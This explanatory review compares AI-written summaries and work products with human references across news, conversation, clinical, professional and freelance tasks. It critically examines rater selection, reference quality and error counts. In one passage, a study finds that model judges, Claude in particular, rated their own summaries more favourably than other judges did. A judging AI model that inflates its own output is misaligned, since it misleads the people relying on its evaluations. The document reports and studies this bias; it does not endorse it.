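To find out how good human summaries could be, Zhang and colleagues recruited six writers on the freelance platform Upwork. The writers had experience with blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions and had done well in a trial on five articles. Three of them summarized each of 100 articles, 50 from each dataset, in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. They received the complete BBC articles. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes.

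Mechanical Turk workers then rated 100 of the new summaries in the same way as before. The figures for the model and the old references are averages over both datasets from the earlier round:

| | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Old references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The comparison is rough. The model's summaries in this table had a limit of one or three sentences, while the writers had a limit of 50 words. A plain average of the old references' scores in the earlier table is also slightly different, at 0.61, 3.67 and 3.47. But the writers' lead over the old references is much too large for these differences to explain.

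To compare the model with the writers more fairly, the researchers had Instruct Davinci write new summaries of the same length as the writers'. The model regularly exceeded word limits, so they asked for 25 words and got about 50. Five new raters and one of the writers then compared 100 pairs without knowing who wrote which summary.

The model and the freelance writers wrote quite differently. For an article about a £140,000 handbag, the model started with "The article discusses a pink Hermes Birkin bag" and listed the main facts. The freelancer began with the history and value of the brand before discussing the bag as an investment. Overall, 92% of the words in the model's summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 81% for the writers. The model often copied whole sentences, which the writers never did in the ten pairs the researchers examined closely.

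On average, raters liked the commissioned writers' summaries and the model summaries equally. The researchers had expected the writers to fit more facts into the same space by rephrasing, but raters found the writers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time.

Preferences were evenly split overall, but the raters often disagreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues report that individual raters had stable leanings, some towards the model and some towards the writers. Agreement on the overall preference, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.07. With two answers chosen equally often, that would mean that two raters agreed about 54% of the time. Alpha was higher, at 0.32, on the simpler question of which summary contained more facts, so the raters could apply a shared criterion when they had one.

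A win rate of 50% can mean that raters can't tell which summary is better, or that they have clear preferences but disagree with each other. The tie here was at least partly due to disagreement, so a few more raters who disliked copied sentences might have given the writers a clear win with the same summaries.

The writer who also rated summaries preferred the model's 57% of the time, although that writer's own summaries copied little. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that people write in one style and prefer to read another. The idea is plausible and would help explain why training on preferences can achieve things that imitation can't. But 57% from one person is weak evidence for it, because with 100 pairs, chance alone moves the percentage by about five points either way.

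### Better answer keys

ROUGE-L improved considerably when the freelancers' summaries were used as references. Its correlation with faithfulness on XSum went from negative to clearly positive. Zhang and colleagues present this as an initial study of one metric and one quality on a small number of articles, but it shows that much of the trouble on XSum came from the references, not from counting shared words.

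Later researchers replaced weak references more cheaply by having a language model write new ones. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, did this for 2,000 articles to compare 19 small models. They first checked the method on the ratings Zhang and colleagues had collected. With references by Qwen1.5-72B, an open model, ROUGE-L's tau with relevance ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.71 on XSum and from 0.67 to 0.78 on CNN/DailyMail.

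However, its tau with coherence on XSum fell from 0.68 to 0.50, and to 0.37 with references written by another model, Llama 2. Systems that had learned the BBC style scored high against the old XSum references and also wrote the smoothest sentences. Replacing the references probably removed this accidental advantage. For factual accuracy, Xu and colleagues used a separate model trained to detect unsupported statements instead of comparing summaries with references.

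Model-written references also have a weakness, because models from the same family may write alike and score too well against each other. Xu and colleagues averaged the results from two reference models to reduce this effect. The resulting score measures how closely a small model's summary resembles a large model's, but no longer how either compares with a person's.

### Weak references or better models

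Judging by the freelancers' ratings, nearly all of Instruct Davinci's lead over the human references in these datasets came from the poor quality of those references. The model scored 0.34 higher than the references on faithfulness, 0.67 higher on coherence and 0.95 higher on relevance. The freelance writers scored 0.29, 0.80 and 0.81 higher. Their lead was therefore about 85% as large as the model's on faithfulness and relevance, and larger than the model's on coherence. In the direct comparison with the freelancers at equal length, the model had no lead.

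GPT-3 without instruction tuning or examples would clearly have lost to the paid freelance writers, so matching them still required a better model. GPT-3 without either scored below even the CNN/DailyMail references on all three qualities. The XSum references were easier to beat, and the same model scored above them on faithfulness and relevance even though it often failed to follow instructions.

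Weak references also held back some models that were fine-tuned on them. Averaged over both datasets, PEGASUS comes close to the freelancers on coherence and relevance. It falls well short only on faithfulness, entirely because of XSum. Zhang and colleagues warn that models fine-tuned on good summaries might do much better than these results suggest, so the advantage of instruction-tuned models over fine-tuned ones was probably also exaggerated.

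These experiments used models from 2022 and earlier. Researchers disagree about whether later models write better summaries than careful people do, and *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) argues that they do. The freelancers also set a modest standard for human writing, since they spent about 15 minutes on each article and had experience writing blogs and product descriptions, not news.

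## The dispute over whether models now summarize better than people

The freelance writers tied with a model from 2022. In 2023, three researchers at Peking University reported that newer models had overtaken people on five tasks. In 2026, another group reported that people were still ahead of much stronger models. Progress in the models can't explain this disagreement, since it should have widened their lead over people. But the two groups used different human summaries, raters and definitions of a mistake.

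### Five tasks with two raters each

*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* covers single news articles, groups of articles on one story, interviews, computer programs, and English news summarized in Chinese. For each task, the researchers collected 50 texts from after September 2021, when the OpenAI models' training data ended. They compared summaries from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the human references and with summaries from one or two smaller models fine-tuned for the task.

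Two graduate students judged each task by comparing every summary of a text with every other. Single articles had six summaries each, which meant 15 comparisons per article and 750 per student. The students' agreement was 0.558 by Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The OpenAI models beat the references on all five tasks. Each pairing had only 100 judgments, so a single narrow win could be luck, but the same result on every task is unlikely to be.

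However, the human references were weak. The researchers followed the methods of existing datasets, so the references for single articles were again bullet-point highlights from a news website. For the Chinese task, they ran those highlights through Google Translate and had a linguistics student correct the output (post-editing).

Other raters then looked for sentences in the human references and in GPT-4's summaries that the source did not support:

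| Unsupported sentences | Single articles | Groups of articles | English to Chinese | Interviews | Programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 13 | 62 | 15 | 15 | 46 | 151 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 43 |

These totals are not adjusted for the number of sentences in each summary. The researchers also separated errors that contradict the source from additions that the source doesn't mention. Their percentages imply about 107 additions in the references and 17 in GPT-4's summaries, which accounts for 90 of the 108 extra errors in the references. The paper describes no check of whether the additions were true. Contradictions are harder to excuse, and the references had more of those too, about 44 against 26, mainly because of the summaries of groups of articles.

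The researchers sampled 100 recent papers, found that about 70% proposed a new way to summarize, and concluded that most such work had become unnecessary. They also called for human experts to write new reference summaries, which suggests that they did not think the references the models had beaten were the best that people can do.

### Stronger references and newer models

Liu and colleagues chose harder texts, most of which came with references written by people who knew the subject or the genre. Their five datasets contain Chinese web novels with synopses by editors, scientific papers with news articles about them, groups of news articles on the same event, recorded academic talks with the papers' abstracts, and European Union laws with official summaries in 24 languages. The researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 between March and May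 2026.

For each of 1,820 texts, three raters independently read six summaries in random order. The raters didn't know which systems had written the summaries or that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six from worst to best without ties. The researchers calculated the win rates from these rankings, counting a win each time a rater ranked one summary above another.

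The human summaries won 66% to 90% of their pairings with the five models. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude on coherence.

Liu and colleagues think that earlier studies favored models because raters gave a single overall verdict, in which fluent writing can hide thin content. Their own results don't fit this explanation well, because the final ranking was also an overall verdict and human summaries won it easily. Scoring four qualities first may have made the raters pay more attention to content, but the researchers didn't test this by having one group rank the summaries without scoring them first.

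The five models also served as judges, and they preferred the human summaries even more often than the raters did, in 70% to 95% of pairings. These figures exclude each model's judgments of its own summaries. When the researchers included them, the human summaries' lead over Claude's on faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points. Because Claude was only one of five judges, it must have judged its own summaries about 1.15 points more favorably than the other models did, on a scale that spans four points.

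The prompts set no word limit, and the models could write up to 1,024 tokens. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. Raters often favor longer summaries, which makes the human lead on informativeness more impressive. However, the token cap may have hurt some model summaries by cutting them off. Raters were told to mark truncated summaries down for coherence if the ending suffered, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

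Changing the prompt made little difference. On 120 texts, human summaries won 71% of comparisons on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness. These figures fell to 66% and 65% when the models first had to list the most important claims and the evidence for them, and to 69% and 64% when the models had to check and revise a draft. With so few texts, chance could account for differences of this size, although better prompting may also help a little.

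### Selecting raters who agree

Of the 787 people who applied to be raters, 167 passed the entrance test. An expert with a doctorate in a relevant field had scored the summaries of 20 texts from each dataset. Candidates scored the same summaries, and their scores had to correlate with the expert's at 0.65 or higher on each of the four qualities. The researchers later excluded raters whose scores correlated with those of the other raters at less than 0.60.

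The raters who remained agreed unusually well. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.70 and 0.84 for the four qualities, compared with 0.07 for overall preference in the experiment with the freelance writers. This filtering removes careless people, but also careful people with different tastes. If the expert consistently rated the human summaries more faithful, a candidate who consistently preferred the models' summaries would probably have failed. Liu and colleagues don't report how the rejected candidates scored the human summaries.

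For summaries of EU law, agreement with an expert is a reasonable requirement, because an ordinary reader may not notice that a summary has turned a permission into an obligation. The requirement makes less sense if the question is which summaries most readers prefer.

It's also unclear how much of the sources the raters read. The prompt for the Chinese novels includes a warning that a text may run to more than 100,000 characters. Agreement on informativeness was highest for the novels (0.84), although a rater would have to know what happens in a novel to judge whether a synopsis leaves out anything important.

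### New summaries under the same instructions

The original references were public, so the models may have seen them in training. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues hired 81 crowd workers who met the same entry requirements as the raters and had them write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset. The writers received the same detailed prompts as the models. They had up to two hours per text and could consult outside sources but could not use AI.

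This is close to the test that the Reddit study lacked, with people trying to write good summaries by a shared definition. The table shows how far the human summaries were ahead of the average model on the same 24 texts per dataset:

| | Informativeness: original references | new summaries | Faithfulness: original references | new summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.34 | +0.38 |
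| Scientific papers | +0.34 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.45 |
| Groups of news articles | +0.38 | +0.44 | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Academic talks | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| EU laws | +0.45 | +0.51 | +0.38 | +0.44 |

The new summaries did better than the originals in every row, though only by 0.03 to 0.09 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' exposure to the original references had hidden part of the human advantage. A simpler explanation is that the new writers followed the same instructions as the models, while the original authors were writing for other purposes. The new writers may also have had a good idea of what the raters wanted, because both groups had met the same requirements.

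The result for novels is a little hard to believe. Someone who reads 500 Chinese characters a minute, which is fast, needs more than three hours to read 100,000. Yet synopses by writers who had two hours for both reading and writing outscored the editors' synopses. Perhaps the 24 texts were among the shorter ones, or perhaps skimming is enough for a good synopsis. Raters who had also skimmed might not have noticed what was missing.

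The freelance writers, who spent about 15 minutes on each news article, had only tied with a much weaker model. The longer texts, the extra time and the selected raters could each have helped the new writers, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Facts from outside the source

Suppose a journalist writing about a malaria study explains that mosquitoes spread the disease, which a paper for specialists may never mention. A checker who compares the article only with the paper will count the explanation as an unsupported claim, just as if the journalist had made it up. The Peking University researchers used this kind of standard when they counted additions as errors.

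Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters, using four automatic methods that split a summary into individual claims and look for evidence for each. With both the source and the web as evidence, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers repeated the check with the source alone, the models averaged 0.741 on the scientific papers, compared with 0.689 for the human references. On the other four datasets, the human summaries still led by about 0.06.

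The choice of evidence changed the winner on only one of the five datasets, the science articles, whose writers had the most reason to explain things. Liu and colleagues argue that people more often add context on purpose, while models more often make things up. The science results fit the claim about people, since the human summaries' score recovered once the checkers could consult the web.

The web check may have overrated the human references, however. The official EU summaries and the abstracts of published papers are online, so a search for evidence could find the reference itself, or a copy, and confirm every claim in it. Liu and colleagues mention no step to prevent this. Such matches can't explain the human lead on four datasets in the check without web access, but they make the recovery of the science articles less convincing.

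### Conversations

Fact-checking gave the opposite result in a study of conversation summaries. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 English conversations and put the datasets' human references through the same checks. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checked each summary for completeness (the share of the conversation's key facts, listed beforehand, that the summary covers) and faithfulness (the share of the summary's claims that the conversation supports).

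On average, the references covered 39% of the key facts. The best model, GPT-5, covered 82%. Averages by type of conversation show where the references fell short:

| | Length of reference (tokens) | Length of key facts (tokens) | Key facts covered: reference | GPT-5 | Claims supported: reference | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 38 | 103 | 39% | 82% | 85% | 93% |
| Media interviews | 47 | 265 | 18% | 70% | 77% | 98% |
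| Screenplays | 415 | 319 | 49% | 75% | 81% | 97% |
| Customer service | 56 | 135 | 32% | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| Healthcare | 333 | 253 | 82% | 91% | 85% | 97% |
| Meetings | 113 | 393 | 15% | 81% | 81% | 98% |

Many of the references were too short to cover all the key facts. For interviews, the key facts fill 265 tokens on average, while the reference has 47, or 18% of that length, and covers 18% of the facts. For daily conversations, the references are 37% as long as the lists of facts and cover 39% of the facts. The two types with long references, screenplays and healthcare, also have the best coverage. The models were told only to summarize the conversation and had no length limit.

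People did fairly well when they had enough space. In healthcare, only three of the 28 models covered more key facts than the references did. Zhou and colleagues credit the experts who wrote these references, though the length probably helped too. In screenplays, the references covered more key facts than 19 of the models did. These results are not visible in the overall finding that human references trail even the weakest model.

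Completeness also depends on what counts as a key fact. Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, drafted the lists of key facts and then reviewed them. Facts it approved both times were included automatically, and the researchers decided only on those it approved at first but not on review, so about 94% of the final facts never needed a human decision. One example list, for a meeting about designing a remote control, has 19 key facts. Four of them record which animal each participant drew, which a colleague who missed the meeting probably wouldn't need to know.

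The faithfulness scores are a more serious problem for the references, because a short summary can still be accurate. The conversation supported only 82% of the references' claims, while every model averaged at least 91%. Some of the gap may again come from outside knowledge, since Zhou and colleagues checked claims only against the conversation, and someone summarizing a television episode may describe things the transcript doesn't mention. They compared their checker with human judgments only on model summaries, and it may do worse on human summaries if people rephrase more freely.

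Human references scored about equally well in both studies when the checkers used only the source. They averaged 80% across the five datasets of Liu and colleagues and scored 82% on conversations. The models' scores differed much more, averaging 76% in one study and between 91% and 96% in the other. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to invent much more than GPT-5 did a few months earlier. Novels and laws may be harder to summarize accurately than conversations, or the automatic methods may have missed evidence that was there. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5 scored 98% on meetings that averaged over 10,000 tokens. Neither group ran both sets of checks on the same summaries, which would help to settle this.

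### One-sentence summaries

The ratings in *References Matter* avoid the problem of unequal length. The documents come from GUMSum, a collection of English texts from 12 genres. People and models each summarized a document in one sentence, and the models had a limit of 380 characters. The people followed written guidelines for writing a summary that could replace the document, so these references suit the test better than highlights or TL;DRs.

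The researchers report that the models typically scored higher than the people. Across four models and four qualities, the models scored higher in nine of the 16 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. They scored higher in six of the eight comparisons on coherence and fluency, but in only three of the eight on relevance and consistency with the source. Liu and colleagues found roughly the same pattern, with people doing better on content and models on style. The differences here are much smaller, perhaps because a single sentence leaves little room to do much better or worse.

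The four models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, and two small ones, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with about three and seven billion parameters respectively. Summaries written by people averaged 4.22 for relevance, and the best model's averaged 4.26, so the models had almost no advantage in choosing what to include.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

| | Human summaries | Models | Language | Length | Judges | Criteria |
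|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* | References modeled on existing datasets, including news highlights | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Mostly English, one task in Chinese | Models adapted length to the source | Two graduate students per task | Overall preference, with a separate count of unsupported sentences |
| Liu and colleagues | Existing references, many by specialists; a new set by 81 crowd workers | Five models from 2026 | English, Chinese and the EU's official languages | Up to 1,024 tokens for models; people wrote less | 167 crowd workers who agreed with experts | Four separate scores, then an overall ranking |
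| Zhou and colleagues | References from 13 conversation datasets | 28 models, mostly from 2025 | English | About 36 to 750 tokens for people; no limit for models | A language model | Coverage of key facts, conciseness, support in the source |
| *References Matter* | Five per document, following guidelines | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two small open models | English | One sentence | Three master's students | Four separate scores, plus best and worst |

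Reference quality is probably a large part of the explanation. For its interview task, *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* followed the method of MediaSum, a dataset of broadcast interviews. Zhou and colleagues took their interviews from MediaSum, whose references covered only 18% of the key facts. A model could easily beat references like these without beating a person trying to summarize the interview. Liu and colleagues tested new human summaries, but only on their own texts. Nobody has yet hired people to summarize the texts on which GPT-4 won, so the size of this effect remains a guess.

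People may also have a greater advantage over models when the source is long. Liu and colleagues split the scientific papers into three equal groups by length and compared scores, apparently from the model judges. The human lead on informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest, and the lead on faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. Even the shorter papers are probably much longer than a typical news article, so the human lead could be smaller still on news. But this pattern may not hold for every model. In the conversation study, GPT-5 covered almost the same share of key facts in long meetings as in short daily chats, while most of the other models covered much less.

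Language doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since people kept their lead on informativeness and faithfulness in all three English datasets that Liu and colleagues used. Prompt wording doesn't explain much either, because changing it had little effect in their tests. Checking facts against outside evidence made a real difference, but only for the science articles.

Nobody has tested how much the choice of raters matters. The graduate students who preferred GPT-4 and the crowd workers who preferred people never judged the same summaries. Liu and colleagues could show their summaries to new readers not screened for agreement with experts, and ask half of them for only an overall ranking. That would show whether selecting the raters or having them score each quality first had helped the human summaries win.

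## References written by experts: clinical summaries and professional work

Doctors write summaries as part of their job. A radiologist ends a report with a short "impression" of the findings, and a hospital physician writes a discharge summary for whoever looks after the patient next. These writers have years of training and other doctors act on what they write, so their summaries should be harder for a model to beat than a TL;DR or news highlights. In the study of conversation summaries, the healthcare references did better against model summaries than the other references did.

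### Four clinical tasks

Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, tested eight language models on four tasks, with references from quite different sources:

| Task | Who wrote the references | Who compared them with the model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions for radiology reports | Attending physicians, during routine care | Five radiologists |
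| Short versions of patients' questions | Three medical experts, who made each question as short as they could | Five hospital physicians |
| Problem lists from intensive-care notes | Attending physicians in intensive care | The same five hospital physicians |
| Plans based on doctor–patient conversations | An earlier language model, with corrections by scribes and physicians | Nobody |

The researchers left out the conversations because reading the transcripts would have taken the physicians too long. For the other three tasks, each physician saw 100 pairs of summaries, one by an expert and one by GPT-4, without knowing which was which. GPT-4 had done best on automatic metrics, and its prompt contained as many examples of expert summaries of similar cases as would fit.

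The physicians judged which summary was more complete, which contained less false information and which contained less unimportant information. They preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of cases and the expert's in 19%, and rated the two equal in 45%. The abstract's claim that the model was equivalent or superior in a majority of cases counts the ties along with the model's wins, for a total of 81%. Counted the same way, the experts were equivalent or superior in 64% of cases. Excluding ties, the physicians preferred the model's summary about 65% of the time.

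The physicians never said which summary they preferred overall, and the percentages appear to pool their answers to the three questions. The two sets of summaries were about equally long, so length can't explain the model's lead in completeness, though it partly could on Reddit. GPT-4's impressions of radiology reports, for example, averaged 47 tokens, and the radiologists' averaged 44.

The experts also made more errors. Van Veen and colleagues found misreadings of ambiguous text in 9% of the experts' summaries and 6% of GPT-4's, altered facts in 4% and 2%, and invented information in 12% and 5%. In one case a physician assumed that the model had invented a urinary tract infection that the notes didn't support, but the error was in the expert's summary.

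As in earlier studies that checked summaries only against their sources, some of the "invented" information may have been true, since a radiologist knows more than the text of the findings. Impressions sometimes say that nothing has changed since an earlier scan, which helps the next doctor, but GPT-4 had no way of knowing this. The researchers told the physicians to disregard such phrases, which made the comparison fairer to the model but left out one advantage of having a radiologist write the impression.

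To estimate possible harm, the researchers examined 71 pairs of radiology and intensive-care summaries in which at least one physician had strongly preferred one summary for completeness or correctness, or at least two had slightly preferred it. They asked what might happen if a doctor relied on the worse one. The experts' summaries scored 22% for the extent of possible harm and 14% for its likelihood, while GPT-4's scored 16% and 12%. These percentages are of all the pairs, including those the researchers didn't examine, which they assumed contributed no harm. The analysis would probably have missed a tumor that both summaries of a scan left out.

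In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies. They questioned whether the design of the study by Van Veen and colleagues justified its claim about outperforming experts, though it was the only one of the 30 that had examined risks to patients. They also doubted that hospitals have much need to automate impressions, the most common subject of the research.

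### Hospital discharge summaries

Discharge summaries are a harder test because the writer has to work through all the notes from a hospital stay. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) compared the narrative part written by GPT-4 Turbo with the one physicians had written at the time, for 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco.

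Twenty-two attending physicians rated both versions without knowing who had written them. The 14 who worked in hospitals also checked both versions against the notes. The physician's summary was never used as the reference, so its errors could be counted too.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
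| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented statements | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Neither the quality ratings nor the reviewers' preferences differed significantly. But the model made 60% more errors, and most of the extra ones were omissions. Omissions make a summary shorter and easier to read, so they probably helped the model on conciseness but hurt it on comprehensiveness. These effects roughly cancelled out in the overall rating.

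The model's individual errors had about the same average potential for harm as the physicians' (1.35 against 1.34), but the model made more of them, which probably explains why reviewers rated its summaries as potentially more harmful overall. Both overall averages were low, on a scale where 1 means distress or inconvenience. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' had the potential for permanent harm. Ten of these 11 were omissions and none was an invented statement, so a safety check for invented statements alone would have missed all 11.

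A later Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a tool built into a hospital's records system in April 2025. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The physicians' summaries and the model's both had a median total of 14 out of 15. Again, the model's were less complete but more concise.

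The clinicians also recorded whether they trusted each summary. Both reviewers trusted 279 of the physicians' summaries (95.5%) but only 249 of the model's (85.3%), and they rejected nine of the model's outright. A hospital could not have seen this difference from the total scores alone.

### Answers to health questions

In HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of how well models answer health questions, OpenAI tested more directly whether experts could still add anything. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer to each conversation, and a language model graded answers against them. OpenAI then had some physicians write answers without AI and others try to improve answers written by its own models.

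The physicians who worked alone scored lower than the models. Those who started from answers by OpenAI's 2024 models improved them. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with its models from April 2025, the physicians' versions were no longer better than the answers they had started from.

If this result holds more widely, expert editing won't necessarily make a model's draft a better reference. But OpenAI was measuring its own models with its own test, and doctors don't normally write long answers to strangers in a chat window. Grading by a list of criteria may also favor answers that mention everything, so a physician could lose points for cutting a long answer down to the two things a worried parent needs to know.

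OpenAI now corrects for length on a related test, HealthBench Professional. *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for that model, reports a length-adjusted score of 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for the company's previous model. The page's table has no score for physicians, so it doesn't show how either model compares with a doctor.

### Comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals in 44 occupations. The researchers worked at OpenAI and tested its models alongside those of three competitors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, along with the spreadsheet, slide deck, report or other product an expert had made. The main results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, which took an expert almost seven hours on average.

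Other professionals in the same occupation judged the results. They saw the request, any attached files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Grok sometimes identified itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

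Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated better than the expert's or as good. Two equally good experts would each score above 50%, because a tie counts in favor of both, so Claude was a little further from parity than its score suggests. OpenAI at least can't have designed the test to make its own model come first, since GPT-5's win rate was 39.0% in the paper's cost analysis and the older GPT-4o's was 12.5%.

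Claude's strength was appearance, such as the layout of slides and documents, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting; for instance, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its files carefully before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Graders have good reason to care about formatting, since a client may not want to send out a report with black squares in it. But a lead in overall preference doesn't show which model is more likely to get the numbers right.

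The launch result is a year old, and much stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra includes no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, uses its own version of the tasks and reports Elo ratings. These are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. It rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between them. These ratings rank the models against each other and can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against professionals.

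Even a model that always beat the expert on these tasks might not be able to do the expert's job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, because it often failed to work out the missing context. Professionals have to work out context all the time, but the instructions in these comparisons already supply most of it.

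### Freelance projects

Human work did much better in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as 3D modeling, architecture, video and data analysis. The freelancers supplied the instructions, the necessary files and their finished work. The projects took 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5.

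Evaluators compared the freelancer's work with that of an AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out many steps by itself. They decided whether the agent had followed the instructions at least as well as the freelancer and whether a reasonable client would accept its work. At launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

Like the GDPval figure, this is a win-or-tie rate against an expert, but it is about one-nineteenth as high. The projects were longer and involved much more design and audiovisual work. The judging was also stricter in some ways, because the agent's work had to be acceptable as well as competitive. The rating scale called the freelancer's work the reference and the agent's the alternative, so the evaluators apparently knew which was which. The freelancers chose which old projects to sell to the researchers, so they probably sent some of their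 better work.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The written justifications for each decision are better evidence that the actual evaluators judged carefully.

It would also help to know how often a second freelancer would pass. Someone given only the written instructions might produce good work that evaluators liked less than the original. The best score a competent person could get is therefore probably below 100%, though surely far above 2.5%.

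The agents' scores have since risen from 2.5% to 16.1% between October 2025 and July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The new results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder lists scores of 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The center developed the index with Scale AI, so the models' developers weren't grading their own work here.

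Some of the improvement came from better software around the models rather than from the models themselves. The center's announcement, which Human Progress reprints, mentions "stronger agent scaffolding", meaning the tools and instructions that let a model work through a project. That distinction matters little to someone who wants to know what AI can now do. The freelancers still won more than four fifths of the comparisons with the best agent.

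### When rare errors are costly

A win rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerously wrong diagnosis as equal losses. To see how bad the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts considered nearly half of them acceptable but weaker than the human's, and about 29% unfit for use. The 29% included roughly 3% that they called catastrophic, a category for things like insulting a customer or recommending fraud. For the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5's work was better.

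If GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, catastrophic failures made up just under 2% of everything it produced. Whether this matters depends on what they cost. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of having an expert try the model once, check the result and redo the task if necessary:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) · H

Running GPT-5 cost under $1 per task, checking its work cost $86, and having the expert do the task from the start cost $361. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected cost of using it is about $307, a saving of $54 per task. Checking uses up most of the possible saving. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, and using it cost more than having the expert do the task from the start.

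The researchers note that this calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Suppose 1.8% of deliverables contain one and the expert never notices. The $54 saving disappears if the average catastrophe costs more than $54 / 0.018, or $3,000. If the expert catches nine out of ten, the break-even point rises to $30,000. That would be a high cost for a badly formatted sales report but not for a medical error or a lawsuit. People make catastrophic mistakes too, and a fair calculation would subtract theirs, but the researchers graded the severity of only GPT-5's failures.

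Small studies can't establish how often such mistakes happen. If a model makes a dangerous error in 1% of summaries, a test of 100 summaries has a 37% chance of finding none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It takes about 300 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Showing that a model makes such errors in 2% of summaries and doctors in 1% would take more than 2,000 summaries from each, by the usual statistical standards. Williams and colleagues found one summary by the model, and none by a physician, with an overall potential for permanent harm, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

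Combining studies would help only if they measured the same thing. Published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for research on medical summaries. A hospital would learn more by checking a few thousand of its own summaries for serious omissions and inventions, and checking its physicians' summaries the same way. The reviewers would need the patients' notes, because they couldn't tell from a summary alone whether it had left out an allergy.

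## Machine translation: the human reference ranked among the systems

Translation researchers regularly check human translations for errors by the same rules they apply to machine translations. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) publishes new texts for research groups and companies to translate with their systems, and people then judge the results. Professional agencies write the reference translations. The agencies vary by language because different sponsors pay for different languages, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For some languages, annotators mark the errors in the human reference as if it were another system's output.

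These results are easier to interpret than most comparisons of summaries. A translation has to convey everything in the source, so translators don't have to decide what to leave out, and one version can't win simply by covering more. The agencies also write their translations to serve as references, unlike the journalists whose highlights became the references for news summaries.

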